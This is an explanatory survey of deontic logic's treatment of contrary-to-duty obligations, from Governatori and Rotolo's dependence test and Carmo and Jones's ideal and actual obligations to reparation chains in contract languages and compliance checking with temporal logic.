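Governatori and Rotolo allow a proof of O(¬d ∧ s) only if the proof already contains O¬d and Os, and no violation of either duty appears before the line that proves the other. Here d, which violates O¬d, appears in line 2, before Os in line 3, so we can't join the two duties. Changing the order of the lines doesn't help, because we need d to prove Os. The owner ought to have no dog and ought to have a sign, but has no obligation to have a sign and no dog together.

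### Removing the violation to test for dependence

The order of the lines in a proof can matter in other cases. Suppose another rule requires a warning sign at any cottage with a gas tank, and this cottage has a gas tank. We may join the two obligations if we prove Os from the gas tank before we mention the dog, but not if we mention the dog first. The rules and facts are the same in both proofs, so the answer shouldn't depend on the order.

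Governatori and colleagues fixed this in 2022 by replacing the condition on order with a test of whether Os depends on the violation d. The test removes the fact d and every rule that concludes d, then checks whether Os still follows. At the cottage without a gas tank, Os no longer follows, so the logic blocks the joint obligation. At the cottage with the tank, Os still follows, so the logic allows "no dog and a warning sign", which is a sensible description of how the place should be.

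The test also handles obligations with several sources. Suppose the rules forbid dogs and snakes, and require a warning sign if there is either. The cottage has both. The results are:

| Joint obligation | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| no dog, and a sign | yes | the snake still requires a sign |
| no snake, and a sign | yes | the dog still requires a sign |
| no dog and no snake | yes | neither ban depends on a violation |
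| no dog, no snake, and a sign | no | without either animal, nothing requires a sign |

Under the older condition, a single proof could establish one of the first two joint obligations but not both.

A duty's dependence on a violation can be harder to see than this. Suppose a cottage must have a locked gate, but a cottage open to visitors must not, and neither rule has priority. Cottages normally count as open to visitors, but one with a dog does not. The dog therefore brings the duty to lock the gate into force by making the conflicting rule inapplicable, although no rule mentions both dogs and gates. Without the dog, the duty no longer follows, so it doesn't combine with the ban on dogs into a single obligation. The example shows that the pragmatic oddity sometimes directly involves defeasible reasoning, although Parent and van der Torre, according to Governatori and colleagues, had suggested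 that it doesn't.

The test is fast. For a theory without joint obligations, an earlier algorithm finds all the conclusions in time proportional to the theory's size. With n simple sentences there are about 2ⁿ possible joint obligations, so no fast method can list them all. But Governatori and colleagues prove that a computer can check any particular one, or all those that occur in the conditions of the rules, in polynomial time. No polynomial-time method is known for Åqvist's systems. The test is faster partly because the language is less expressive. Its rules contain only simple sentences and their negations, with no "or".

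### What the restriction leaves open

The test for dependence doesn't fit Governatori and Rotolo's own explanation of the oddity, which is that the joint obligation is impossible to comply with. Suppose you have broken a promise to Ann and another to Ben, and you owe each of them an apology. Your duty to apologise to Ben doesn't depend on what you did to Ann, so the logic allows the joint obligation to keep your promise to Ann and apologise to Ben. But you can't comply with that obligation either, because you have already broken the promise to Ann. If impossibility caused the oddity, this joint obligation would be odd too. Since it sounds acceptable as a list of what you owed each person, dependence seems the better explanation.

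Blocking the joint obligation also has limited practical effect. The cottage owner still has both separate obligations, and satisfying each of them means removing the dog and putting up a sign. To avoid doing both, he has to work out his obligations again after the dog has gone, when the rule about signs no longer applies. The restriction makes a practical difference mainly when another rule has a joint obligation as its condition, which this logic permits.

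### Obligations with control sets

Two treatments from 2025 use general methods for reasoning with incomplete information. *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, published in December, uses default logic, in which a rule yields its conclusion as long as nothing rules it out. Each norm has a condition, a conclusion and a set of constraints. A derivation carries two "control sets", which record what must and must not follow from the premises. A derivation that violates one of these requirements is called a "paraproof", because it has the form of a proof but does not establish its conclusion.

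In the paper's example, a manager fails to review a budget. To handle this breach, the paper adds a constraint to each norm, requiring the obligations in a derivation to be consistent with the facts it uses. The proof that she ought to review the budget uses no facts, while the proof that she ought not to submit it uses the fact that she hasn't reviewed it. Joining the two gives an obligation to review the budget and not submit it. But this derivation includes both the duty to review and the fact that she didn't, which violates the constraint, so it is a paraproof rather than a proof.

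This blocks the oddity by checking whether the obligations fit the facts, whereas Governatori and colleagues' test checks whether one obligation depends on breaking another. It would therefore also prevent joining the manager's broken duty with the duty to apologise for some unrelated mistake, if that derivation used the fact that she hadn't reviewed the budget.

The additional constraint causes difficulty when a sanction depends on the duty still being in force. In another of the paper's examples, if someone double-parks and ought not to double-park, she ought to pay a fine. Deriving the fine requires both the ban and the fact that she broke it. The fine follows only because the ban lacks the constraint that the manager's norms have. Whoever writes the norms must therefore decide for each one whether it should still hold after it is violated.

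### Obligations as constraints on possible worlds

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, from July 2025, uses answer set programming. A program contains facts, rules and constraints, and a solver searches for "answer sets", which are sets of conclusions that fit all of them. Each answer set serves as a possible world. An obligation to help becomes a constraint that excludes any world in which the man doesn't help. Since people break obligations, the constraint doesn't apply if other parts of the program establish that he doesn't help.

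If the program leaves open what the man does, the solver finds two worlds for Chisholm's example, one where he helps and tells and one where he does neither. If we add the fact that he doesn't help, only the second world remains, so he doesn't tell. The dog example works the same way, with a sign required if there is a dog and forbidden otherwise. Neither example has a world that combines the primary duty with its repair, so the oddity doesn't arise.

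A drawback of this encoding is that the primary duty has almost no effect. Before we know what the man does, the world in which he stays at home is as acceptable as the world in which he helps, because staying at home switches off the only constraint against it. A second version of the encoding adds a marker, "ignore obligation", to worlds where the constraint is off, and a solver could use it to prefer worlds without the marker. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter had already used soft constraints of this kind in 2023 to rank the answer sets.

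The encoding also cannot handle a second breach. The constraint against telling the neighbours when he stays at home allows no violation. If he stays at home and tells them anyway, no answer set exists, so the program gives no result for the worst of Chisholm's four worlds. Gentle murder has the same problem, since every world with a murder must include a gentle murder.

A longer example in the paper does give every duty an escape clause. John has borrowed a car and must return it by noon, with the battery as full as before. A wrecked car excuses him from returning it, illness excuses lateness, and lack of money excuses a low battery. If he falls ill and returns the car at two in the afternoon, the program reports that he failed to return it by noon. But if he is late without a listed excuse, there is again no answer set, so the program cannot represent his simply breaking the rule.

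## Ideal and actual obligations in Carmo and Jones's logic

José Carmo and Andrew Jones use one operator for what should have happened and another for what should happen now that an obligation has been breached. In their logic, if you have decided to break a promise, you have an ideal obligation to keep it and an actual obligation to apologise. Because the operators differ, the two obligations never combine to produce the pragmatic oddity.

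Jones and Ingmar Pörn had drawn a similar distinction in *Ideality, sub-ideality and deontic logic* (1985). In their view, deontic detachment yields what should ideally be the case, while factual detachment yields what should be the case in the actual circumstances, which are often not ideal. Carmo and Jones published their logic in 1997 and revised it in 2002, 2013 and 2022. It adds an account of when each kind of obligation arises.

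### Two kinds of fixedness

In this logic, O(B/A) means that in any context where A is fixed, B is obligatory if it is possible. What is fixed depends on whether we hold people's decisions constant:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ₐA | A is fixed, given what the agents have decided |
| □ₚA | A is fixed, and would be even if they had decided otherwise |
| OₐB | B is actually obligatory |
| OᵢB | B is ideally obligatory |

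Suppose you promised to help a friend on Friday but have decided not to go. Your absence is fixed given your decision, but it wouldn't be if you had decided to go. If a flood has cut off her village, your absence is fixed whatever you decide.

Each kind of fixedness has its own rule of factual detachment. ◇ₐB means that B is possible given the agents' decisions, and ◇ₚB means that it is possible if their decisions can vary:

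(O(B/A) ∧ □ₐA ∧ ◇ₐB ∧ ◇ₐ¬B) → OₐB

(O(B/A) ∧ □ₚA ∧ ◇ₚB ∧ ◇ₚ¬B) → OᵢB

The last two conditions in each rule require that it be possible to meet the obligation and possible to violate it. Nothing settled is therefore obligatory, unlike in Åqvist's systems, where everything settled is. Gabbay and Schlechta (2010) question this restriction by asking whether someone who is unable to kill their grandmother is no longer obliged not to kill her.

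Another rule applies when the condition is still open:

(O(B/A) ∧ ◇ₚ(A ∧ B) ∧ ◇ₚ(A ∧ ¬B)) → Oᵢ(A → B)

There is a matching rule for actual obligations.

### The broken promise

Let k be "you keep your promise" and s be "you say sorry". The norms are O(k/⊤), O(¬s/k) and O(s/¬k), and you don't keep the promise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds some facts about what is possible. You have decided not to keep the promise, so □ₐ¬k is true, but you could have kept it, with or without an apology. You have not apologised yet and can still do so or not. The obligations then follow in four steps:

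| Line | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oᵢk | O(k/⊤), and you could have kept or broken the promise |
| 2 | Oᵢ(k → ¬s) | O(¬s/k), and you could have kept it with or without an apology |
| 3 | Oᵢ(k ∧ ¬s) | lines 1 and 2, by joining |
| 4 | Oₐs | O(s/¬k), □ₐ¬k, and you can still apologise or not |

Ideally you ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but actually you ought to apologise. The violation is expressed by Oᵢk ∧ ¬k, where k means that you keep the promise. You have no actual obligation to keep the promise because, given your decision, it is fixed that you will break it. According to the Encyclopedia, this solution meets all nine of Carmo and Jones's requirements.

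The method also works without dates or actions, as in the example of the dog and the warning sign. There is a dog, and its owner can still put up a sign or not:

| Is the dog's presence fixed? | Ideal obligation | Actual obligation |
|---|---|---|
| no | no dog and no sign | no dog and no sign |
| yes, given the owner's decision to keep it | no dog and no sign | a sign |
| yes, whatever anyone decides | a sign | a sign |

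In the last case, the rule against dogs no longer yields an obligation of either kind, so Oᵢ cannot express its violation. Gabbay and Schlechta propose defining a norm O(B/A) as violated if A is now true and B is false, but at some earlier point the norm was in force and it was possible to comply.

### A decision you can still reverse

Rönnedal objects in the Encyclopedia that merely deciding to break a promise should not change your actual duty. The argument asks which obligations are supposed to guide action:

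- **Both kinds:** you cannot apologise and also keep the promise without apologising.
- **Neither kind:** the logic gives no advice.
- **Only ideal obligations:** the actual ones have no purpose.
- **Only actual obligations:** you can escape the duty to help by deciding not to help.

Rönnedal considers the last option the only reasonable one for Carmo and Jones, but finds its consequence unacceptable. He argues that as long as you can still help your friend, you ought to, because you can change your mind.

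The gentle murder case shows how serious this problem is. If Doe has decided to kill his mother, the killing counts as fixed. Under the logic, he then actually ought to kill her gently and has no actual obligation not to kill her. Prakken and Sergot avoid this result because they don't treat an act as fixed just because the agent has decided to do it.

The logic also allows □ₐA to be true when A is false, since people don't always do what they have decided to do. Suppose you decide on Monday to stay at home, then change your mind and help on Friday. On Monday, you still had an actual obligation to apologise for not helping.

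One possible reply is that both kinds of obligation guide action. The ideal obligation requires you to reconsider your decision, and the actual one specifies what to do if you don't. A doctor might similarly tell a patient to stop smoking and, since he refuses, to have regular check-ups. You never have to meet both obligations, because if you decide to help after all, your absence is no longer fixed and the duty to apologise lapses. But then the actual obligation is little more than the conditional norm "if you don't help, apologise".

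A better reply is to count your absence as fixed only when you can no longer help, such as after the last train has left. Until then, your decision doesn't change what you ought to do. Afterwards, you have an actual obligation to apologise, but the ideal obligation to help remains, because you would have caught the train if you had decided differently. This answers Rönnedal's objection, but it gives up part of Carmo and Jones's account by replacing "fixed given what the agents have decided" with ordinary settledness. It also shares the main drawback of dated obligations, which is that some advice comes too late to use. Gabbay and Schlechta also recommend representing time and intentions explicitly, because leaving them implicit often leads to counterintuitive results.

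### Seven conditions on obligations in a context

Carmo and Jones's semantics uses a function called ob, rather than a ranking of worlds, to specify what is obligatory in each context, where a context is any set of worlds. For each world w, a model also specifies av(w), the set of worlds that are possible given the agents' decisions, and pv(w), the set of worlds that are possible if those decisions can vary. OₐB is true at w if B is obligatory in the context av(w) and false in at least one world in av(w). OᵢB has the same truth condition, with pv(w) in place of av(w).

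The logic represents a sentence by the set of worlds where it is true, so Y ∈ ob(X) means that Y is obligatory in context X. Across the versions of the system, the conditions on ob are:

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5(a) | ∅ ∉ ob(X) | Nothing impossible is obligatory. |
| 5(b) | If Y ∩ X = Z ∩ X, then Y ∈ ob(X) if and only if Z ∈ ob(X) | Only what happens inside the context matters. |
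| 5(c) | If Y ∈ ob(X) and Z ∈ ob(X), then Y ∩ Z ∈ ob(X) | Two obligations in one context combine. |
| 5(d) | If Y ⊆ X ⊆ Z and Y ∈ ob(X), then (Z∖X) ∪ Y ∈ ob(Z) | If Y is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that if X, then Y. |
| 5(e) | If Y ⊆ X, Z ∈ ob(X) and Y ∩ Z ≠ ∅, then Z ∈ ob(Y) | An obligation remains in any narrower context where compliance is still possible. |
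| 5(f) | If Y ∈ ob(X) and Y ∈ ob(Z), then Y ∈ ob(X ∪ Z) | What is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in their union. |
| 5(g) | If Y ∈ ob(X), Z ∈ ob(Y) and X ∩ Y ∩ Z ≠ ∅, then Y ∩ Z ∈ ob(X) | If Y is obligatory, and Z is obligatory given Y, then both together are obligatory, if possible. |

Condition 5(e) is a form of strengthening of the antecedent that lets us add any condition to an obligation as long as compliance remains possible. The ranking semantics is more restrictive, since even in system G the added condition must be permitted. This difference is important because most repair norms have forbidden conditions.

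Carmo and Jones had already built some strengthening into the conditional operator. In the 2002 system, O(B/A) is true if A and B are jointly possible and B is obligatory in every context within A where B is possible. With 5(e), checking the context A itself is enough. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) uses this simpler definition.

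### Why the conditions conflict

In 1997 Carmo and Jones proposed conditions 5(a) to 5(d) and suggested adding 5(e). In *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016), a term paper written in 1996 with Jones as adviser, Kjos-Hanssen gave a counterexample in which 5(e) conflicts with the other conditions. Carmo and Jones responded in 2002 by weakening 5(c), so that two obligations combine only if it is possible to meet both in the given context.

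The earlier example of the book and the plants shows why the original 5(c) was too strong. In the context where you do exactly one of your two duties, each is still possible, so by 5(e) each remains obligatory. The original 5(c) then makes it obligatory to do both, which is impossible in this context and violates 5(a). The weaker version leaves you with two conflicting obligations without producing a contradiction.

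The 2013 system kept 5(e), the weaker 5(c) and the other three conditions. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2017), also by Kjos-Hanssen, shows that this is not enough. Conditions 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) imply that once you violate any duty, you ought to do any unrelated thing. Take a promise and the painting of your house, and assume that you can do both, either one, or neither:

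| Line | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You ought to keep your promise. | assumption |
| 2 | If you keep your promise or do not paint your house, you ought to keep your promise. | 5(e) |
| 3 | You ought to keep your promise or paint your house. | 5(d) |
| 4 | If you break your promise, you ought to keep it or paint your house. | 5(e) |
| 5 | If you break your promise, you ought to paint your house. | 5(b) |

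Line 3 follows because 5(d) allows two ways to comply. You can keep the promise, or you can fall outside the context in line 2 by breaking the promise and painting the house. You therefore comply if you keep the promise or paint the house. The same proof shows that if you break your promise, you ought *not* to paint your house.

Van der Torre and Tan's restriction on the order of inferences would block this proof. Line 3 weakens the duty to keep the promise, and line 4 then adds a condition under which nobody can fulfil the original duty.

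Benzmüller and colleagues made the first computer version of the logic by translating the 2013 semantics into higher-order logic, which existing theorem provers can handle. They proved that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid. Their version includes 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e), so it has the same problem and also yields the duty to paint the house.

### Two notions of obligation, or a ranking

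Kjos-Hanssen argues that 5(d) and 5(e) belong to different notions of obligation. Suppose each context has a set of ideal worlds. On one notion, something is obligatory if it is true in all of them. On the other, it is obligatory only if it is true in all the ideal worlds and in no other world of the context.

If your ideal is to keep the promise and not apologise, "keep the promise" is obligatory under the first notion but not the second, because it is also true when you keep the promise and apologise needlessly. With suitable assumptions about how ideals change between contexts, the first notion satisfies 5(d) and the second satisfies 5(e).

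This proposal also bears on whether a logic of repair needs a ranking. Prakken and Sergot considered one essential, while Carmo and Jones concluded in 2002 that it was not and conjectured that settledness was the key. Kjos-Hanssen takes a middle position. We can define an ordering from the worlds that are ideal in each context by counting one world as at least as good as another if it is ideal in every context where the other is.

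Gabbay and Schlechta find a ranking in the 2002 system itself. If O(B/A) holds and B is true in exactly the best A-worlds, then B must remain obligatory in any narrower context where it is possible. Together with 5(d), this makes the best worlds in that context the best A-worlds that remain, as in a ranking. This property comes from the truth condition for O(B/A), but actual and ideal obligations don't require it. Gabbay and Schlechta call this mismatch perhaps the deepest discrepancy in the system.

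They also show that the 2002 axioms, which Carmo and Jones had claimed only to be sound, are incomplete. Suppose p is obligatory given p and q, and also given p and not q. In every model of the system, p is then obligatory given p, but the axioms can't prove this because none of them corresponds to condition 5(d). Gabbay and Schlechta propose replacing the semantics with a finite ranking and a single accessibility relation. This makes the system simpler and more uniform but gives up the separate kinds of fixedness that distinguish actual from ideal obligations.

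### If not an A, then a C

Dropping 5(d) would block the proof about painting the house, but an absurd result can still be derived without that condition. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) derives one from 5(b), 5(e) and 5(f) in another system, which Carmo and Jones proposed in *Carmo and Jones’ logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022).

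James is taking an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F, from best to worst. The argument starts with two reasonable norms, that if he gets an A or a B, it ought to be an A, and that if he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C:

| Line | If the grade is | It ought to be | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | A | assumption |
| 2 | C or D | C | assumption |
| 3 | A or B | A or C | line 1, by 5(b) |
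| 4 | C or D | A or C | line 2, by 5(b) |
| 5 | A, B, C or D | A or C | lines 3 and 4, by 5(f) |
| 6 | B, C or D | A or C | line 5, by 5(e) |
| 7 | B, C or D | C | line 6, by 5(b) |

Lines 3 and 4 only rephrase the assumptions. For example, when the grade is A or B, "A or C" can be true only if the grade is A. Line 5 still seems reasonable, because James can meet the obligation by getting an A. But line 6 rules out an A and keeps the obligation because a C is still possible, so James ought to get a C even though he could get a B.

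A simple ranking of the grades gives the right answer. The best of B, C and D is B, so if James doesn't get an A, he ought to get a B. Line 5 is true in this ranking because the best grade overall is an A, but line 6 is false. Line 6 adds the condition that he doesn't get an A. Not getting an A is forbidden, and we can't infer from the ranking that an obligation still holds under a forbidden condition.

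The result gets worse if we apply 5(e) again. Since James ought to get a C if his grade is B, C or D, he also ought to get a C if it is B or C. If we add the obvious norm that he ought to get a B in that case, he has two obligations and can't meet both.

The same argument applies to repair norms if A is keeping a promise, B is breaking it but apologising and paying compensation, C is breaking it and only apologising, and D is breaking it and doing neither. The two assumptions are that you ought to keep the promise rather than break it and make full amends, and that you ought to apologise rather than do nothing. It follows that if you break the promise, you ought to apologise and *not* pay. A logic with this consequence is unreliable for deciding between full and partial repair.

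### At most one forbidden world

Kjos-Hanssen also classifies every finite model of the full 1997 system, which has conditions 5(a) to 5(e) and the original 5(c). There are only three kinds:

- Nothing is obligatory in any context.
- In each context, the only obligations are to do what is already true throughout it.
- There is one forbidden world, and the only substantive obligation is to avoid it.

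Even the third kind of model can't represent both the duty to keep a promise and the duty to apologise for breaking it. Suppose the forbidden world is the one where you break the promise and don't apologise. The model correctly yields an obligation to apologise if you break the promise, but no obligation to keep it, because breaking it and apologising is also acceptable. This reduces the two norms to "keep your promise or apologise", much as the merged rule "return the book on time or pay" treated a fine as a price.

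Kjos-Hanssen used the proof assistant Lean to verify the classification and the argument about grades. The classification depends on the original 5(c), so it does not cover the later systems. It is still not known whether the version with the weaker 5(c) has a similar classification.

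## Chains of obligation and repair in contracts and legal compliance

Carmo and Jones's logic gives absurd results when a breach allows both full and partial repair, but contracts often provide for several levels of repair. A company that supplies a faulty service may have to replace it within three days or, failing that, refund the customer and pay a penalty. In *Logic of Violations*, Governatori and Rotolo (2006) introduced an operator that lists an obligation and its repairs in order.

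### Building a chain from separate clauses

With the operator ⊗, OA ⊗ OB means that A is obligatory and that, if someone violates this obligation, B becomes obligatory and compensates for the violation. In OA ⊗ OB ⊗ OC, C compensates for the failure to do B. Doing A or B satisfies OA ⊗ OB, as with an ordinary "or", but the order matters because A is better than B. The merged rule "return the book on time or pay" did not rank its two options in this way.

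Contracts often spread a reparation chain over several clauses. Suppose a seller delivers office furniture and sends an invoice for £10,000 on 1 March. The contract has three clauses about payment:

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1. The buyer must pay £10,000 within 7 days of the invoice. | invoice ⇒ O(pay) |
| 2. If she does not, she must pay the price plus 5% interest, £10,500, within 21 days of the invoice. | invoice, ¬pay ⇒ O(pay with interest) |
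| 3. If she does neither, the seller may terminate the contract. | invoice, ¬pay, ¬pay with interest ⇒ P(terminate) |

The conditions of each rule come before the arrow. Governatori and Rotolo's merging rule joins an obligation to any rule whose conditions include its violation. If Γ and Δ stand for any other conditions, the simplest case is:

From Γ ⇒ OA and Δ, ¬A ⇒ OB, infer Γ, Δ ⇒ OA ⊗ OB.

Clauses 1 and 2 therefore yield invoice ⇒ O(pay) ⊗ O(pay with interest). Clause 3 applies when the buyer has violated both of these obligations, so it goes at the end:

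invoice ⇒ O(pay) ⊗ O(pay with interest) ⊗ P(terminate)

*On compliance of business processes with business contracts* (Governatori, Milosevic and colleagues, 2007) allows a permission only at the end of a chain. Nobody can violate a permission, so no repair could follow one.

The three original clauses are now redundant. A chain makes another rule redundant in any of three cases:

- The rule has the same conditions and lists only the first part of the chain, like clause 1.
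- The rule adds the violation of the first items to the conditions and lists what comes next, like clauses 2 and 3.
- The rule adds the violation of a middle item to the conditions and leaves that item out of the list, like "invoice, ¬pay with interest ⇒ O(pay) ⊗ P(terminate)".

Governatori and Rotolo build every chain before they delete anything, because a redundant clause can still combine with another to produce a new rule.

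One violation may call for several repairs. If another clause makes a late buyer pay the seller's collection costs, the merging rule builds a second chain, O(pay) ⊗ O(pay costs), and the buyer must satisfy both. A choice between repairs is harder to express, because the language has no "or". In Governatori and Rotolo's example, John eats a cake his mother was keeping for guests, and she tells him to buy another or apologise. They represent this with two chains, one listing the new cake first and the other listing the apology first. John can satisfy both chains by doing either.

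### Three ways the sale could go

Governatori and Rotolo classify situations by how far down the chain the parties have to go. The 2007 paper adds the last of these four classes:

- **Ideal:** the rule applies, and the party meets the first obligation.
- **Sub-ideal:** the party violates the first obligation but carries out a repair from the chain.
- **Non-ideal:** the party violates the first obligation and every repair.
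- **Irrelevant:** the rule does not apply, for example because the seller never sent an invoice.

If a contract has several rules, one non-ideal result makes the whole situation non-ideal. Otherwise, one sub-ideal result makes it sub-ideal. The sale could then go as follows:

| What happens | £10,000 by 8 March? | £10,500 by 22 March? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays £10,000 on 6 March. | yes | not required | ideal: full compliance |
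| The buyer pays £10,500 on 15 March. | no | yes | sub-ideal: compliance after repair |
| The buyer pays £10,000 on 20 March, and the seller terminates the contract on 23 March. | no | no, £500 short | non-ideal: breach |

The second result depends on merging the clauses first. If they were kept separate, the sale would be non-ideal, because the buyer's payment of £10,500 on 15 March complies with clause 2 but violates clause 1, which has no repair of its own.

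The third buyer has paid most of what she owes, but a partial repair doesn't count. Governatori and colleagues likewise classify a supplier as non-ideal if it refunds a customer without paying the penalty the contract also requires.

Taken literally, the 2007 definition makes a situation sub-ideal if any later item in the chain happens, including the last item, the seller's termination. The third buyer would then count as compliant because the seller ended the contract. To avoid this flaw, a checker should accept only obligations as repairs and treat a final permission as a consequence of the breach.

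### Which responses count as repairs

Merging also solves some of the earlier puzzles. In Chisholm's example, the duty to help and the rule for the man who stays at home combine into Oh ⊗ O¬t. If he stays at home, the situation is sub-ideal if he tells nobody and non-ideal if he tells his neighbours he is coming, so he ought not to tell them.

In Belzer's story of the secret, the four rules combine into two chains, "don't tell Gorbachev, or else tell Reagan" and "don't tell Reagan, or else tell Gorbachev". Telling both is sub-ideal under each chain, but telling only Gorbachev is non-ideal under the first. So once you have told Gorbachev, you ought to tell Reagan. The ranking semantics and input/output logic needed a separate priority to derive this obligation.

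The considerate assassin's rules give a different result. They combine into "don't kill, or else offer a cigarette", but the ban on offering cigarettes remains a separate rule with no repair. The situation is non-ideal whether or not the killer offers a cigarette, so the conflict between the rules is visible in the logic.

These results assume that every response to a violation compensates for it, which is often false. Suppose a traffic code forbids hitting people and requires a driver who hits someone to stop. The merging rule produces "don't hit anyone, or else stop". A driver who injures a cyclist and then stops is therefore in the same class as a buyer who pays late with interest, even though stopping does not compensate the cyclist.

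In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) accepts that a norm can have this form without legally compensating for the violation. Someone who knows the law therefore has to decide which clauses to merge.

### Repairs in other contract languages

*Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes* treats a contract as a series of states and notes that repair clauses resemble contrary-to-duty obligations. It reports a consensus that such obligations cause no problems once a logic represents time. This fits most commercial contracts, where the repair comes after the breach.

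The contract language CL takes this approach. Prisacariu and Schneider (2011), in *A Dynamic Deontic Logic for Complex Contracts*, build the repair into the obligation, so whoever writes the contract chooses it. In one of their notations, O(α)⌈C means that α is obligatory and that clause C applies if the party does not do α. Prohibitions can have repairs in the same way. The furniture contract becomes:

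O(pay)⌈(O(pay with interest)⌈P(terminate))

Violating an obligation that has no repair breaches the whole contract. The repair C applies in the state after the violation. This works for late payment but not for cases like gentle murder, where the second obligation concerns how the violating act itself is done. Prisacariu and Schneider say that CL avoids the gentle murder paradox but does not capture its wording.

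CL leaves out many practical details. Its actions are instantaneous and have no amounts, so "£10,000 within 7 days" has to be part of an action's name. Its obligations also don't specify who owes them. *An automatic tool for checking multi-party contracts* (2018) adds party names to the operators, so the duty to pay can be assigned to the buyer and the right to terminate to the seller.

L4, a language described by Watt and colleagues in *Deontics and Time in Contracts*, has explicit deadlines. Each rule can specify which rules take effect if a party fulfils it and which take effect if a party violates it. A deadline runs from when its rule takes effect. The buyer's second deadline would therefore be 14 days after the first one passes, instead of 21 days after the invoice.

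Symboleo, which Sharifi and colleagues introduced in 2020, distinguishes obligations from powers. A power lets a party change the legal relationship, for instance by suspending an obligation or terminating the contract. Non-payment can trigger the seller's power to terminate, but using that power doesn't repair the buyer's breach, so Symboleo avoids the flaw in the 2007 definition.

OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) sets a standard file format for legal rules. It includes chains, which it calls "suborder lists" and credits to Governatori and Rotolo. An author records a penalty in one statement and links it to the norm it compensates for in another, called a reparation statement. One penalty can therefore serve many norms, and its amount can change while the norm stays the same. OASIS gives the example of statutory damages that rise from $500 in 2000 to $750 in 2006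 and $1,000 in 2010. A program has to apply the amount in force when the offence took place. Explicit links also avoid the problem with the driver, since the duty to stop becomes a repair only if an author links it to the injury.

These design choices may matter more than the ⊗ operator itself. In *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, Lang (2020) translates a substantial part of the logic of chains into classical modal logic.

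### Checking a company's procedures

A company may want to know in advance whether its normal procedures could breach a contract. Governatori and colleagues compare every path through a business process with the chains in the contract. Their example is a sample contract for internet services, which contains this chain:

1. The supplier must provide a service of the agreed quality.
2. If it does not, it must replace the service within three days.
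3. If it does not do that either, it must refund the customer and pay a $1,000 penalty.
4. If it fails to do so, the customer may charge it $100 for each hour without the service.

They then imagine an analyst who designed the supplier's process without consulting the contract. If the supplier fixes a fault within three days, the path is sub-ideal. If the supplier misses that deadline, the process ends with no refund or penalty, so the path is non-ideal. Comparing the process with the contract also shows that the process sets no time limit for delivery, although the contract requires delivery within a day of the order.

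The comparison distinguishes omissions from violations that have already happened. If a process has no step for paying an invoice, a designer can make it fully compliant by adding one. If a path already includes a missed payment deadline, adding a later payment with interest can at best make it sub-ideal.

*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2013) reports on the development and evaluation of a compliance checker called Regorous. Such checks can be slow because a process can have many possible paths. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row already allow 1,024 paths, and tasks that can run in any order add more. *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen) proves that checking compliance is computationally hard even for structured processes and conditional obligations with deadlines.

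In later work, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues describe compliance checking as NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. They add that real processes are usually simple enough for a computer to try every path. An exhaustive search may not be feasible where computing power is limited, as on a blockchain.

### Compensated violations in temporal logic

Many programs that check software use linear temporal logic, which describes a sequence of states. In this logic, GA means that A is true from now on, and FA means that A is true now or at some later time. Governatori argues that the logic may be unsuitable for norms because it can give wrong results when someone has compensated for a violation.

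His example is a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. Suppose a company with no court order collects both, then destroys the personal information without looking at it. Destroying the personal information excuses the violation of collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it was not allowed to collect medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed that collecting the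 medical information was illegal.

Let A be "the company collects personal information" and D "it collects medical information". Governatori translates the ban on A as G¬A, "the company never collects personal information". If permission is the absence of a ban, "A is permitted" becomes ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to FA, "the company collects personal information at some time".

The rule that a ban on A implies a ban on D then becomes G¬A → G¬D. The company collects personal information, so G¬A is false and the formula is true whatever happens to the medical information. The other formulas are also true because the company destroyed the personal information. The translation therefore classifies the company as compliant. The ban on collecting personal information has disappeared because the company broke it, much as in the drowning effect.

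Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in this translation. "You may do it" does not mean "you will do it". With C for "there is a court order" and B for "the company destroys the personal information before accessing it", they classify every possible course of events with three formulas, the first slightly simplified here:

| Class | Formula | Meaning |
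|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) | Without a court order, the company never collects either kind of information. |
| Compliance after repair | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) | It illegally collects personal information at least once, always destroys it later, and never illegally collects medical information. |
| Violation | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))) | It illegally collects medical information, or illegally collects personal information and never destroys it. |

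The company collected medical information without a court order, so the third formula correctly classifies its conduct as a violation. Alechina and colleagues add that a real law would set a time limit for destroying the information, because FB is true even if the company waits ten years.

Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He accepts that his argument defeats only one translation, and that someone could write formulas to exclude all the illegal courses of events. But they would first have to work out which norms apply in each case, and he wants the logic to do that reasoning. In the table, for example, Alechina and colleagues worked out that both permissions depend on a court order and wrote this into the formulas. The formulas don't represent the link between the two permissions.

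The reply therefore shows that temporal logic can describe compliance with the act, but not that it can derive the conditions for compliance from the act's own rules. For three short sections, a person can derive those conditions by hand. For a long statute with many exceptions, another system would have to determine which obligations are in force before a temporal logic program could check them.

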